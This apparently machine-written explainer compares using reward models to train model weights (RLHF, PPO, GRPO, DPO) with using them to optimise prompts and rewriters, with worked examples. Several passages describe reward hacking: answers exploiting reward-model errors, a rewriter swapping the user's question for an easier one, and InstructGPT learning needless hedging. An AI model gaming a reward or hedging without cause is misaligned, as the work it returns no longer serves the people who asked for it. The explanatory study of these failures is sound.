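# Using reward models to optimise prompts compared with using them to fine-tune model weights

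## What a reward model scores, and what can be changed to raise the score

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a language model's answer a numerical score, which stands in for a person's opinion of the answer. Developers use reward models because improving a language model takes far more judgements than people can supply on demand, and because nobody has written rules for much of what people like in an answer, such as its tone or the right amount of detail.

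Reward models are best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. In RLHF, a developer adjusts the language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text, to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely. The output also depends on the prompt, the text the model receives, so a developer can instead leave the weights unchanged and look for a prompt that produces higher-scoring answers. Researchers now do both, and their comparisons of the two have had mixed results.

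### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models learn from comparisons between answers. Suppose a parent writes, "Explain to my ten-year-old why the moon seems to change shape." One answer is a correct textbook paragraph about orbits. Another suggests switching on a lamp in a dark room and having the child turn around slowly with an orange held at arm's length. An annotator picks the lamp answer, and that choice becomes one training example.

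The standard recipe, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in textbook form, starts from an existing language model. The developer adds a small layer that converts the model's final internal state into a single number, where the original model would have produced the next word. Training then fits those numbers to the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the request, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ is

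$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the lamp answer scores 1.2 and the textbook answer 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$, so the predicted chance that an annotator picks the lamp answer is about 73%.

The training loss penalises the reward model for giving a low probability to the choice the annotator really made. With $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one, it is

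$$\mathcal{L}=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss on this example is 0.31 if the annotator chose the lamp answer and 1.31 if they chose the textbook paragraph. In the second case, training will push the two scores closer together and may reverse their order. A reward model can be trained on a modest amount of data. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the one for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for RLHF, according to the online edition of Lambert's RLHF Book. Annotators ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs.

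The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%, so a score of zero has no meaning of its own, and scores from two different reward models are not on a common scale. Both answers in a training pair respond to the same request, so the loss does not change if the reward model adds one constant to the scores of all answers to one request and a different constant for another request. Scores of 1.2 on the moon question and 0.9 on a tax question therefore do not mean that the parent got the better answer.

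Average scores can be compared if they cover the same set of requests, because the constant in each request's scores then cancels. The constants may not cancel if a developer rewrites the request and has the reward model score the answer against the rewritten version. When optimising prompts, it is therefore more reliable to score each answer against the user's original request.

### Judges and tests

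Much research on "rewards" involves no reward model in this sense. One substitute is an LLM judge, a language model that a researcher instructs in plain text to score or compare answers. The RLHF Book reprints the instructions from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models. Under these instructions, the judge must compare two answers on helpfulness, accuracy, depth and a few other qualities, without favouring either for its position or length, and then give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. A judge needs no preference data of its own, and a researcher can change its criteria by editing the instructions.

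How well judges perform depends on the task. Lambert reports that they tend to score below trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that, on reasoning problems, models that write a critique before scoring typically beat models that output only a number, given the same underlying language model. The advantage appeared mainly when the scorer had to pick among several finished or partial solutions.

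The other substitute is a verifiable reward, a score that a rule or test computes. For example, a program can check whether the final number in a mathematical solution matches the known answer, or run generated code against unit tests. The score doesn't depend on annotators' taste, but it requires a known answer or a specification, as Liu and colleagues point out, so this method can't score the moon explanation. It also often gives just one score at the end of a long solution, without showing where the solution went wrong.

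These differences matter when comparing results. Suppose better prompts beat weight training on mathematics problems scored by exact match. A gain of five percentage points means five more problems solved in every hundred. A rise in the average reward-model score from 0.4 to 0.9 does not translate into a number of problems solved, and some of it may come from answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is known as overoptimisation. Rewards also differ in how much information they give an optimiser. A failed unit test comes with an error message and a judge can supply reasons, but a standard reward model returns only a number, which is much less useful to a method that revises prompts by having a language model read about past failures. A win for prompting under a verifiable reward is therefore only weak evidence about what would happen under a learned reward model.

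Two experiments can be hard to compare even when both use learned reward models. Researchers usually grade a reward model by how often it gives the higher score to the better answer in a test pair. Liu and colleagues caution that this accuracy may not match how well the model selects among many samples or guides reinforcement learning.

### Three ways to raise the average

In reinforcement learning, the thing being improved is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the request $x$ and the action is a whole answer $y$, so the policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability distribution over answers. A rollout is one complete answer, generated and scored. For a task such as fixing a bug or booking a trip, the rollout covers the entire attempt, including any tool use.

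The quantity to raise is the expected reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

This quantity is the average score over many draws, each consisting of a request from the collection $\mathcal{D}$ and the policy's answer to it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats changing weights, changing prompts and selecting among samples as three ways of raising this average. Each method replaces the original policy with a different one.

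If the model answers the parent's request with the textbook paragraph 90% of the time and the lamp demonstration 10% of the time, its expected reward on that request is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.30.

A developer with access to the weights can train them by sampling answers to this request and thousands of others, scoring the answers, and adjusting the weights slightly to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Many rounds of this might raise the probability of the lamp answer to 70% and the expected reward to 0.90. The parent still types the same request, and the model still generates one answer. The new weights also apply to every other request, including kinds the developer never sampled.

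A developer who works on the prompt keeps the model's weights frozen and places some text in front of the request, perhaps "Explain with things the reader has at home and can hold." If that raises the probability of the lamp answer to 60%, the expected reward is 0.80. The new policy is $\pi_p(y\mid x)=q(y\mid p,x)$, where $q$ is the frozen model and $p$ is the added text. The developer can look for a single instruction to use for all requests, which is called prompt search. Alternatively, a second model, called a rewriter, can produce new wording for each request. For the parent, it might specify that the child is ten and that a hands-on demonstration would help. The developer then trains the rewriter's weights, while the model that answers stays frozen.

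Best-of-n sampling can raise the score without changing the weights or the prompt. The system generates $n$ answers, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. With $n=16$, the chance that at least one is the lamp answer is $1-0.9^{16}$, or about 81.5%, and the expected reward is about 1.0. Every request requires sixteen generations and sixteen scorings. Lambert notes that best-of-n is a common baseline for RLHF, and that related techniques often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query.

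The 70% and 60% here are invented, so the example does not rank the methods. It does show that best-of-n depends on how often the model already gives a good answer. If the lamp answer came up once in ten thousand samples instead of once in ten, sixteen tries would find it about 0.16% of the time. Training and prompting can change how often a good answer comes up.

### How far the answers have moved

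A higher score is worth less if the model has lost its other abilities on the way, so researchers also measure how far the new policy has moved from the old one. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model before any optimisation, and the logarithm is the natural one. To estimate the divergence, a researcher samples answers from the new policy, works out how many times likelier each one has become, and averages the logarithms. The result is zero if nothing has changed. In the example, best-of-16 moved the lamp answer from 10% to 81.5% and the textbook answer from 90% to 18.5%, which gives

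$$0.815\,\log\frac{0.815}{0.10}+0.185\,\log\frac{0.185}{0.90}\approx 1.42.$$

The formula contains only probabilities, so a trained model or a well-prompted one that gave the lamp answer 81.5% of the time would have the same KL divergence of 1.42. Researchers can therefore plot methods as different as best-of-n and reinforcement learning on one graph, with KL on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical.

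For best-of-n there is a limit on the divergence that depends on nothing except the number of samples:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\le \log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

At $n=16$ this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84, and the example's 1.42 is below it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the right-hand side is only an upper bound on the divergence, although several well-known papers on RLHF gave it as the exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, which raises that answer's probability from 50% to 100% and gives a divergence of log 2, about 0.69. The formula, however, grows without limit as $n$ increases.

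The correction is small for ordinary prose. Beirami and colleagues also show that the old formula overshoots by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ if no single answer has a probability above $\delta$. With sixteen samples ($n = 16$) and no answer likelier than one in a million, that is less than 0.0005. Paragraph-long answers will usually meet this condition because a paragraph can be worded in so many ways. One-word and multiple-choice answers will not, so the old formula can be very inaccurate for them.

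The bound rises slowly, from 1.84 at 16 samples to 4.55 at 256, which takes sixteen times as much compute. The rate at which the selected answer outscores a single ordinary answer also shows diminishing returns, because it cannot exceed $n/(n+1)$ with $n$ samples, and this limit is already 94% at 16 samples.

There is no comparable guarantee for prompts. Limiting a prompt's length does not usefully limit the divergence because, as Wahi observes, a one-line instruction can change a model's behaviour substantially, while a long addition may change it very little. In weight training, developers usually control the divergence directly by subtracting a penalty for it from the reward.

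### Who can use which method

Training a model's weights requires access to them. A developer with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and train it. Most customers of a closed commercial model use it through an API, which accepts and returns text, and have no access to the weights. If the provider sells fine-tuning as a service, customers can have the model trained, but only with the methods and kinds of reward the provider supports.

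Prompt search and best-of-n work through an API, since both only require sending text and scoring the responses. A reward model on the developer's own machine can score answers from a closed model on a company's servers. A developer who trains a rewriter needs its weights but can still use the answering model through an API.

Training produces new weights, which people cannot read as they would text, whereas prompt search produces a prompt that a colleague can inspect, edit or restore to an earlier version. Wahi warns, though, that a readable instruction can still have unforeseen effects. An API user may also be unable to measure those effects as a KL divergence, because the calculation needs the probability of each answer under both policies and not every provider reports it. The bound for best-of-n still holds, since it requires only $n$.

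## The case for training the model's weights

The main argument for training the weights is that the improvement becomes part of the model. Training can turn something the model seldom did into its usual behaviour, without users having to add a prompt to each request. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to do this with a reward model.

### RLHF step by step

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers started from GPT-3, which had learned to continue text from the internet and often treated a request as text to continue. When they asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it wrote more story assignments.

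The researchers first dealt with this through supervised fine-tuning, training GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. This stage helps because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model already produces, although developers have since trained some base models with reinforcement learning directly. The researchers then trained the reward model on contractors' rankings of answers, most of which came from the fine-tuned models.

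The last stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. It repeated the cycle of sampling, scoring and adjusting the weights, and each round sampled from the newly adjusted model. A developer can also pause to collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers, retrain the reward model on them and resume training.

### The objective and its solution

A developer who pursued the reward alone could end up with a model that gives the same few high-scoring answers over and over, or one that exploits the reward model's mistakes. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

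$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the full derivation. For a single request, write out the KL divergence and put everything inside one average:

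$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator on the right would be a policy if its values added up to 1. Dividing by their sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

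In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to maximise is

$$-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Its probability for each answer is the reference policy's probability multiplied by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

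In the moon example, the reference policy gave the lamp answer (score 1.2) 10% of the time and the textbook answer (score 0.2) 90% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the best policy gives the lamp answer 23% of the time. This rises to 45% with $\beta=0.5$ and 86% with $\beta=0.25$.

Under the same formula, training could make rare behaviour common. Suppose the lamp answer came up once in ten thousand samples. At $\beta=0.1$, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies its odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the best policy gives it 69% of the time. Best-of-16 would find it about 0.16% of the time. An answer with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, however high its reward.

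The arbitrary constants in reward-model scores don't change the best policy here. If every answer to one request scores 100 points higher, $Z(x)$ cancels the increase.

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, though, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Training has to approach $\pi^*$ by sampling, which weakens the argument about rare behaviour. An answer with a probability of one in ten thousand appears in fewer than 1% of batches of 64 samples, and an update cannot reinforce an answer that never appears. Such an answer might still become common if training reinforces hands-on demonstrations on other requests, where they come up more often, and the behaviour generalises.

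### How PPO and GRPO change the weights

PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods. They sample answers and make each one more or less likely according to its advantage, which is how far its reward is above or below the expected reward. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the algorithms change the probability of each token given the text before it.

In PPO the expectation comes from a value model, a second network that estimates from the request and the answer so far what reward the finished answer will get. PPO also reuses each batch of samples for several updates. By the later updates the model is no longer quite the one that generated the samples, and large steps become risky. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limit the steps with this objective:

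$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\big],\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}.$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model generated it, and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. If updates raise the probability of a token with a positive advantage from 10% to 12%, the ratio is 1.2, and raising the probability further does not increase the objective for this batch. The minimum matters when an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction. If a token with a negative advantage has risen from 10% to 15%, the clipped term would understate the penalty, so the objective uses the unclipped term and keeps pushing the probability back down.

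Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ the average was 0.82. Without clipping or any penalty it was −0.39, worse than acting at random, mainly because of a very low score on one task. These were small networks controlling simulated bodies, so the results are weak evidence about language models, but researchers still adopted the method for RLHF. Clipping limits how much the model can change on each batch, and the KL penalty limits the total change over training.

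GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same request and uses their average reward as the expectation. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

and every token in the answer gets that same advantage. Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.212, so the advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update makes the best answer likelier and the worst one less likely, while the two in the middle have no direct effect. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but puts the KL penalty in the training loss instead of subtracting it from each reward.

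Comparing answers within a group suits reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to the same request. Dividing by the group's standard deviation has a drawback, however. Scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give the same advantages as scores of 0, 0.50, 0.50 and 1, even if a gap of 0.01 is well within the reward model's error. With a reliable test, the same division gives rare successes a large advantage. If one answer in 64 is correct and scores 1 while the rest score 0, its advantage is about +7.9 and each failure's is about −0.13. Lambert points out that groups where nearly every answer fails can come from the hardest problems and carry a strong training signal.

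### What has to fit in memory

PPO with a learned reward model involves four networks. The developer trains the policy and the value model, and uses a frozen reference policy and a frozen reward model for scoring. Training a weight takes far more memory than using it, because the optimiser also stores gradients and running averages. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per weight for a network in training and 2 bytes for a frozen one.

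Dropping the value model saves a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* describes the value model as typically comparable in size to the policy, although Ouyang and colleagues initialised theirs from a 6-billion-parameter reward model even when the policy had 175 billion parameters.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves more. It freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that it adds to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the model uses

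$$W'=W+BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is small. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. With $r=16$, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers in its place, or 0.8% as many. Switching the added matrices off recovers the original model, so the reference policy needs no separate copy. After training, the developer can add $BA$ into $W$ permanently, and the model then runs at its old speed.

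The estimates below assume that every network has 7 billion parameters and exclude the memory used to process and generate text, which can be large.

| Gigabytes for | PPO | GRPO | GRPO with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 112 | 112 | 15 |
| Reference policy | 14 | 14 | shared with the policy |
| Reward model | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Value model | 112 | none | none |
| Total | 252 | 140 | 29 |

GRPO's saving comes with more generation. Lambert notes that it often uses far more samples per prompt than other RLHF methods, since an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. *GEPA* reports that its prompt-search method needs far fewer rollouts than GRPO.

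### What training offers

Rafailov and colleagues argue for training as a way to select the desired behaviour from everything a model has learned. A model trained on internet text has learned from a lot of mediocre code and some excellent code, and a developer wants it to write the excellent kind, even if that is rare. Likewise, a model should be able to identify a misconception that half the population holds without repeating it in half of its answers. The introduction to the RLHF Book adds that RLHF trains a model on judgements of whole answers, including which kinds to avoid, whereas imitation only trains it to predict the next token of a good example. According to the book, this helps RLHF generalise better to new domains.

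InstructGPT offers some evidence that trained behaviour needs no prompt. It gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, about twice as often as GPT-3, even without an instruction to be truthful. The exception was the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 at the same size. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but without that request the advantage disappeared. On toxicity, training seems to have made the model better at following the prompt without changing its default behaviour much.

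There is also evidence that training carries over to inputs it did not cover. InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, though its training data contained little of either. Ouyang and colleagues showed this only with selected examples, but *DeepSeekMath* measured such carryover. The paper applied GRPO to about 144,000 questions related to two English mathematics benchmarks, using a reward model trained on correctness labels instead of human preferences. Scores rose on every reported benchmark, including Chinese ones.

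A habit trained into the weights can also appear where it is unwanted. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that the result couldn't be predicted accurately. The researchers suspect that the reward model scored hedging highly because their instructions to contractors favoured humility. Training also lowered scores on several standard language benchmarks until the researchers mixed in some of the original training text. This was an early case of the forgetting that later work tries to prevent by updating prompts and weights together.

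### InstructGPT against a prompted GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues also compared RLHF directly with prompting. To give GPT-3 a fair chance, two of them competed to write the best prefix, which is text placed before the user's request. Each spent an hour with the model and submitted their two best prefixes. The winning prefix was the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score on a set of validation prompts. The paper that established RLHF thus also used a reward model to choose a prompt for a frozen model, although from only four candidates.

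Contractors then compared answers to prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and to GPT-3 with the winning prefix 71% of the time (±4 points). An hour of prompt-writing therefore raised GPT-3's share of wins from about 15% to about 29%. Even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the prompted GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

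The comparison favoured training in several ways. InstructGPT had learned from contractors' written answers as well as from the reward model, and a version trained only to imitate those answers already beat the prompted GPT-3. The test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They got similar results on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, but left out the prompted GPT-3 because those prompts already suited GPT-3. The contractors who judged the answers had also supplied the training data, although a separate group who had supplied none of it gave similar verdicts.

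Another result from the paper suggests that changing weights is not better in itself. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. The resulting models did about as well as GPT-3 with the winning prefix. Most of the examples were easy-to-grade tasks, such as classification, while more than half of customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

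The 71% figure is now mostly of historical interest. GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, whereas people who optimise prompts today usually start with a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Four handwritten prefixes also could not show what an automated search would find.

### Reward models in current training

Since 2025, much of the attention has moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) examines DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 as a case study. The report describes R1-Zero, a version DeepSeek made by running GRPO directly on a base model, with a reward based only on rules that checked whether the answer was correct and in the required format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because it had found that they might lead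 to reward hacking in large-scale training. Early in the project, it had also tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution, but dropped them partly because it is hard to define a step or judge whether an intermediate step is right.

Rules cannot cover everything people want from a model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that a correctness check does not settle which other qualities to reward, such as style, consistency or length, or how much to reward them. Developers have kept learned rewards for these qualities and for tasks with no single right answer, though often in a new form. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that for tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek-V4 uses rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria, and a generative reward model, which writes an assessment before it gives a score.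 GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include expressiveness, creativity and consistency over a long conversation. The survey reports similar practices in Kimi K2 and Qwen3, but cautions that developers often document them only partly.

The reward reaches the final DeepSeek-V4 model indirectly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) first trains separate experts in areas such as mathematics and coding, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then trains a single student model to match the probabilities that more than ten of these experts assign to the student's own answers.

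*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) notes that a single overall score can be unreliable on open-ended tasks, which is one reason for the change of form. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that a model which has to judge everything at once examines nothing closely. Their reward model first picks a few criteria that matter for the case, such as factual accuracy, and then rereads the answers against them. They trained it with GRPO, penalising it whenever its verdict differed from the human label. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a generative reward model learns to reproduce the median scores of several frontier models before it helps train a policy. The check is exact, but it measures agreement with other models, which can share the same errors.

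Rules and learned rewards also work together. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone. But generative reward models take longer to run than those that output only a number, and Liu and colleagues suggest lighter scorers when volume is high.

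### The objection that training is needlessly heavy

Many researchers find RLHF cumbersome. Rafailov and colleagues call it "a complex and often unstable procedure", and some of them repeated the complaint a year later in a paper with other collaborators, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Their own remedy still trains the weights. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ gives the reward in terms of the policy:

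$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same request, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. A developer can therefore fit the policy directly to human comparisons, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues found this method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), at least as effective as PPO for sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The 2024 paper found that DPO can also be overoptimised, so developers still need to watch how far the model has moved.

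Defenders of RLHF also say that it takes little computation compared with building the model. InstructGPT's supervised stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and its PPO stage 60, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. The RLHF Book puts reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 at 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million that went into its base model. This is a good argument for a company that has just paid for pretraining, but a weaker one for someone who downloads a finished model for free and has to choose between an afternoon of prompt-writing and a training run. Reinforcement learning's computation is also rising relative to pretraining's. The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs.

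A more basic objection comes from the superficial alignment hypothesis. *LIMA*, a 2023 paper, proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to answer in. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to teach the format, and perhaps a good prompt would be too. Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model a great deal, but says the gains appear mainly on narrow tests of chat and often fail to carry over to harder tasks. He points out that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can lead a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests. He also cites the Allen Institute for AI, which raised the average benchmark score of its small model OLMoE from 35 to 48 mainly by changing how it trained the model after pretraining.

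These examples make it hard to argue that later training only affects style. But they do not include a comparison with a carefully optimised prompt. The OLMoE gain also came from all of post-training, not just the reward-based part. Lambert's own explanation is that post-training draws out abilities the base model already has, and a prompt might draw out some of them too.

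## The case for training a model that rewrites prompts

If post-training mostly draws out abilities that a model already has, a developer may be able to draw out the same abilities by changing the model's prompt. Users seldom write prompts that do this well, so the developer can train a second model, a rewriter, to improve each request before a frozen model answers it. This is the closest form of prompt optimisation to RLHF. The developer still uses a reward and policy gradient to train a network's weights, but that network writes prompts and is often much smaller than the one that answers.

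### How the reward reaches the rewriter

Write $\pi_\theta(p\mid x)$ for the probability that a rewriter with weights $\theta$ turns the request $x$ into the prompt $p$. The frozen model $q$ reads $p$ and gives an answer $y$, which the reward model scores. The expected reward is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_p \pi_\theta(p\mid x)\,R(x,p)\Big],\qquad R(x,p)=\sum_y q(y\mid p)\,r(x,y).$$

$R(x,p)$ is the average score of the frozen model's answers to $p$. It does not contain $\theta$, so the gradient acts only on the rewriter's probabilities:

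$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_p \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(p\mid x)\,R(x,p)\Big].$$

Nobody can sum over every possible prompt. But $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the sum into an average over prompts that the rewriter samples. The log-probability of a prompt is also the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens $p_1, p_2, \dots$, so

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;p\sim\pi_\theta,\;y\sim q}\Big[r(x,y)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(p_t\mid x,p_{<t})\Big].$$

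To use this formula, the developer samples a rewrite, has the frozen model answer it, and adjusts the rewriter's weights to make every token of that rewrite more likely, in proportion to the answer's score. The formula contains no derivative of $q$ or $r$, so the answering model can be one that the developer reaches only through an API, and the score can come from a reward model, an LLM judge or a unit test.

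Subtracting a baseline that depends only on $x$ leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the rewriter's probabilities always sum to 1. PPO and GRPO therefore work here as they do in RLHF. *PromptRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies GRPO to a rewriter for an image model and includes some images made from the user's unaltered prompt in each group, so the rewards for rewrites are compared with those for the original wording as well as with one another.

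The reward is noisier here than in ordinary RLHF because it depends on an answer that the frozen model samples after reading the rewrite. Suppose one rewrite of the moon question leads to the lamp answer 60% of the time and another only 10% of the time. Their average rewards are 0.80 and 0.30. If the developer samples one answer to each, the better rewrite scores higher 54% of the time, the two tie 42% of the time, and the worse one scores higher 4% of the time. Sampling more answers per rewrite reduces the noise but requires more generation. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same problem affects models that learn by GRPO to write one system prompt for many requests.

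In RLHF, the KL penalty limits how far the answers move, whereas here it limits how far the rewriter's prompts move from those of the starting rewriter. By the data-processing inequality, the answers then diverge no further than the prompts do. But this limit is relative to what the starting rewriter would have produced, and that rewriter may already have changed the user's meaning. *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) also describes the penalty as keeping prompts close to language that people can understand.

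### Scoring against the user's own words

The reward in these formulas, $r(x,y)$, judges the answer against the original request. If it were $r(p,y)$, which judges the answer against the rewrite, the rewriter could raise its score by changing the question. It could replace the parent's request with "What is the Earth's natural satellite called?", which the frozen model would answer correctly every time. Even a smaller change, such as leaving out the child's age, would make the textbook paragraph a good answer.

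Counting every rewrite as a separate request also creates a statistical problem, because the arbitrary constants in the reward model's scores no longer cancel within a GRPO group. Training may then favour a type of prompt merely because the reward model gives high scores to all answers to it.

Scoring answers against the user's original request removes the prompt rewriter's incentive to substitute a different question, but the reward model must still detect when an answer has drifted from what the user wanted. In an early image system, the reward permitted considerable drift.

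### Promptist and PRewrite

Early users of image generators learned to add phrases such as "concept art" or "sharp focus" to get more attractive pictures. Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained a rewriter called Promptist to do this for Stable Diffusion, which they kept frozen. They collected 90,000 prompts that people had engineered by hand, made simpler versions of each, and trained GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, to turn the simple versions into the engineered ones. They then trained it further with PPO.

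The reward combined two learned scores. One came from an aesthetic predictor trained on human ratings of images. The other came from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. With $i_x$ and $i_p$ for the images from the original and rewritten prompts, the reward before the KL penalty was

$$\big[\mathrm{aes}(i_p)-\mathrm{aes}(i_x)\big]+\min\big(20\,\mathrm{CLIP}(x,i_p)-5.6,\;0\big).$$

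CLIP always compared the image with the original prompt. The second term is zero when the similarity is at least 0.28 and a penalty below that. On prompts from real users, Promptist raised the average aesthetic score from 5.47 to 6.26, while similarity fell from 0.28 to 0.26. In the formula, these averages give a gain of about 0.79 for aesthetics and a loss of about 0.4 for relevance, so the reward favoured rewrites that gave up some relevance for better-looking images. Hao and colleagues considered 0.26 relevant enough, and prompts engineered by hand also scored 0.26. They also found that long rewrites sometimes produced attractive but misleading images, especially when the user had typed only a word or two, so they varied the maximum length during training.

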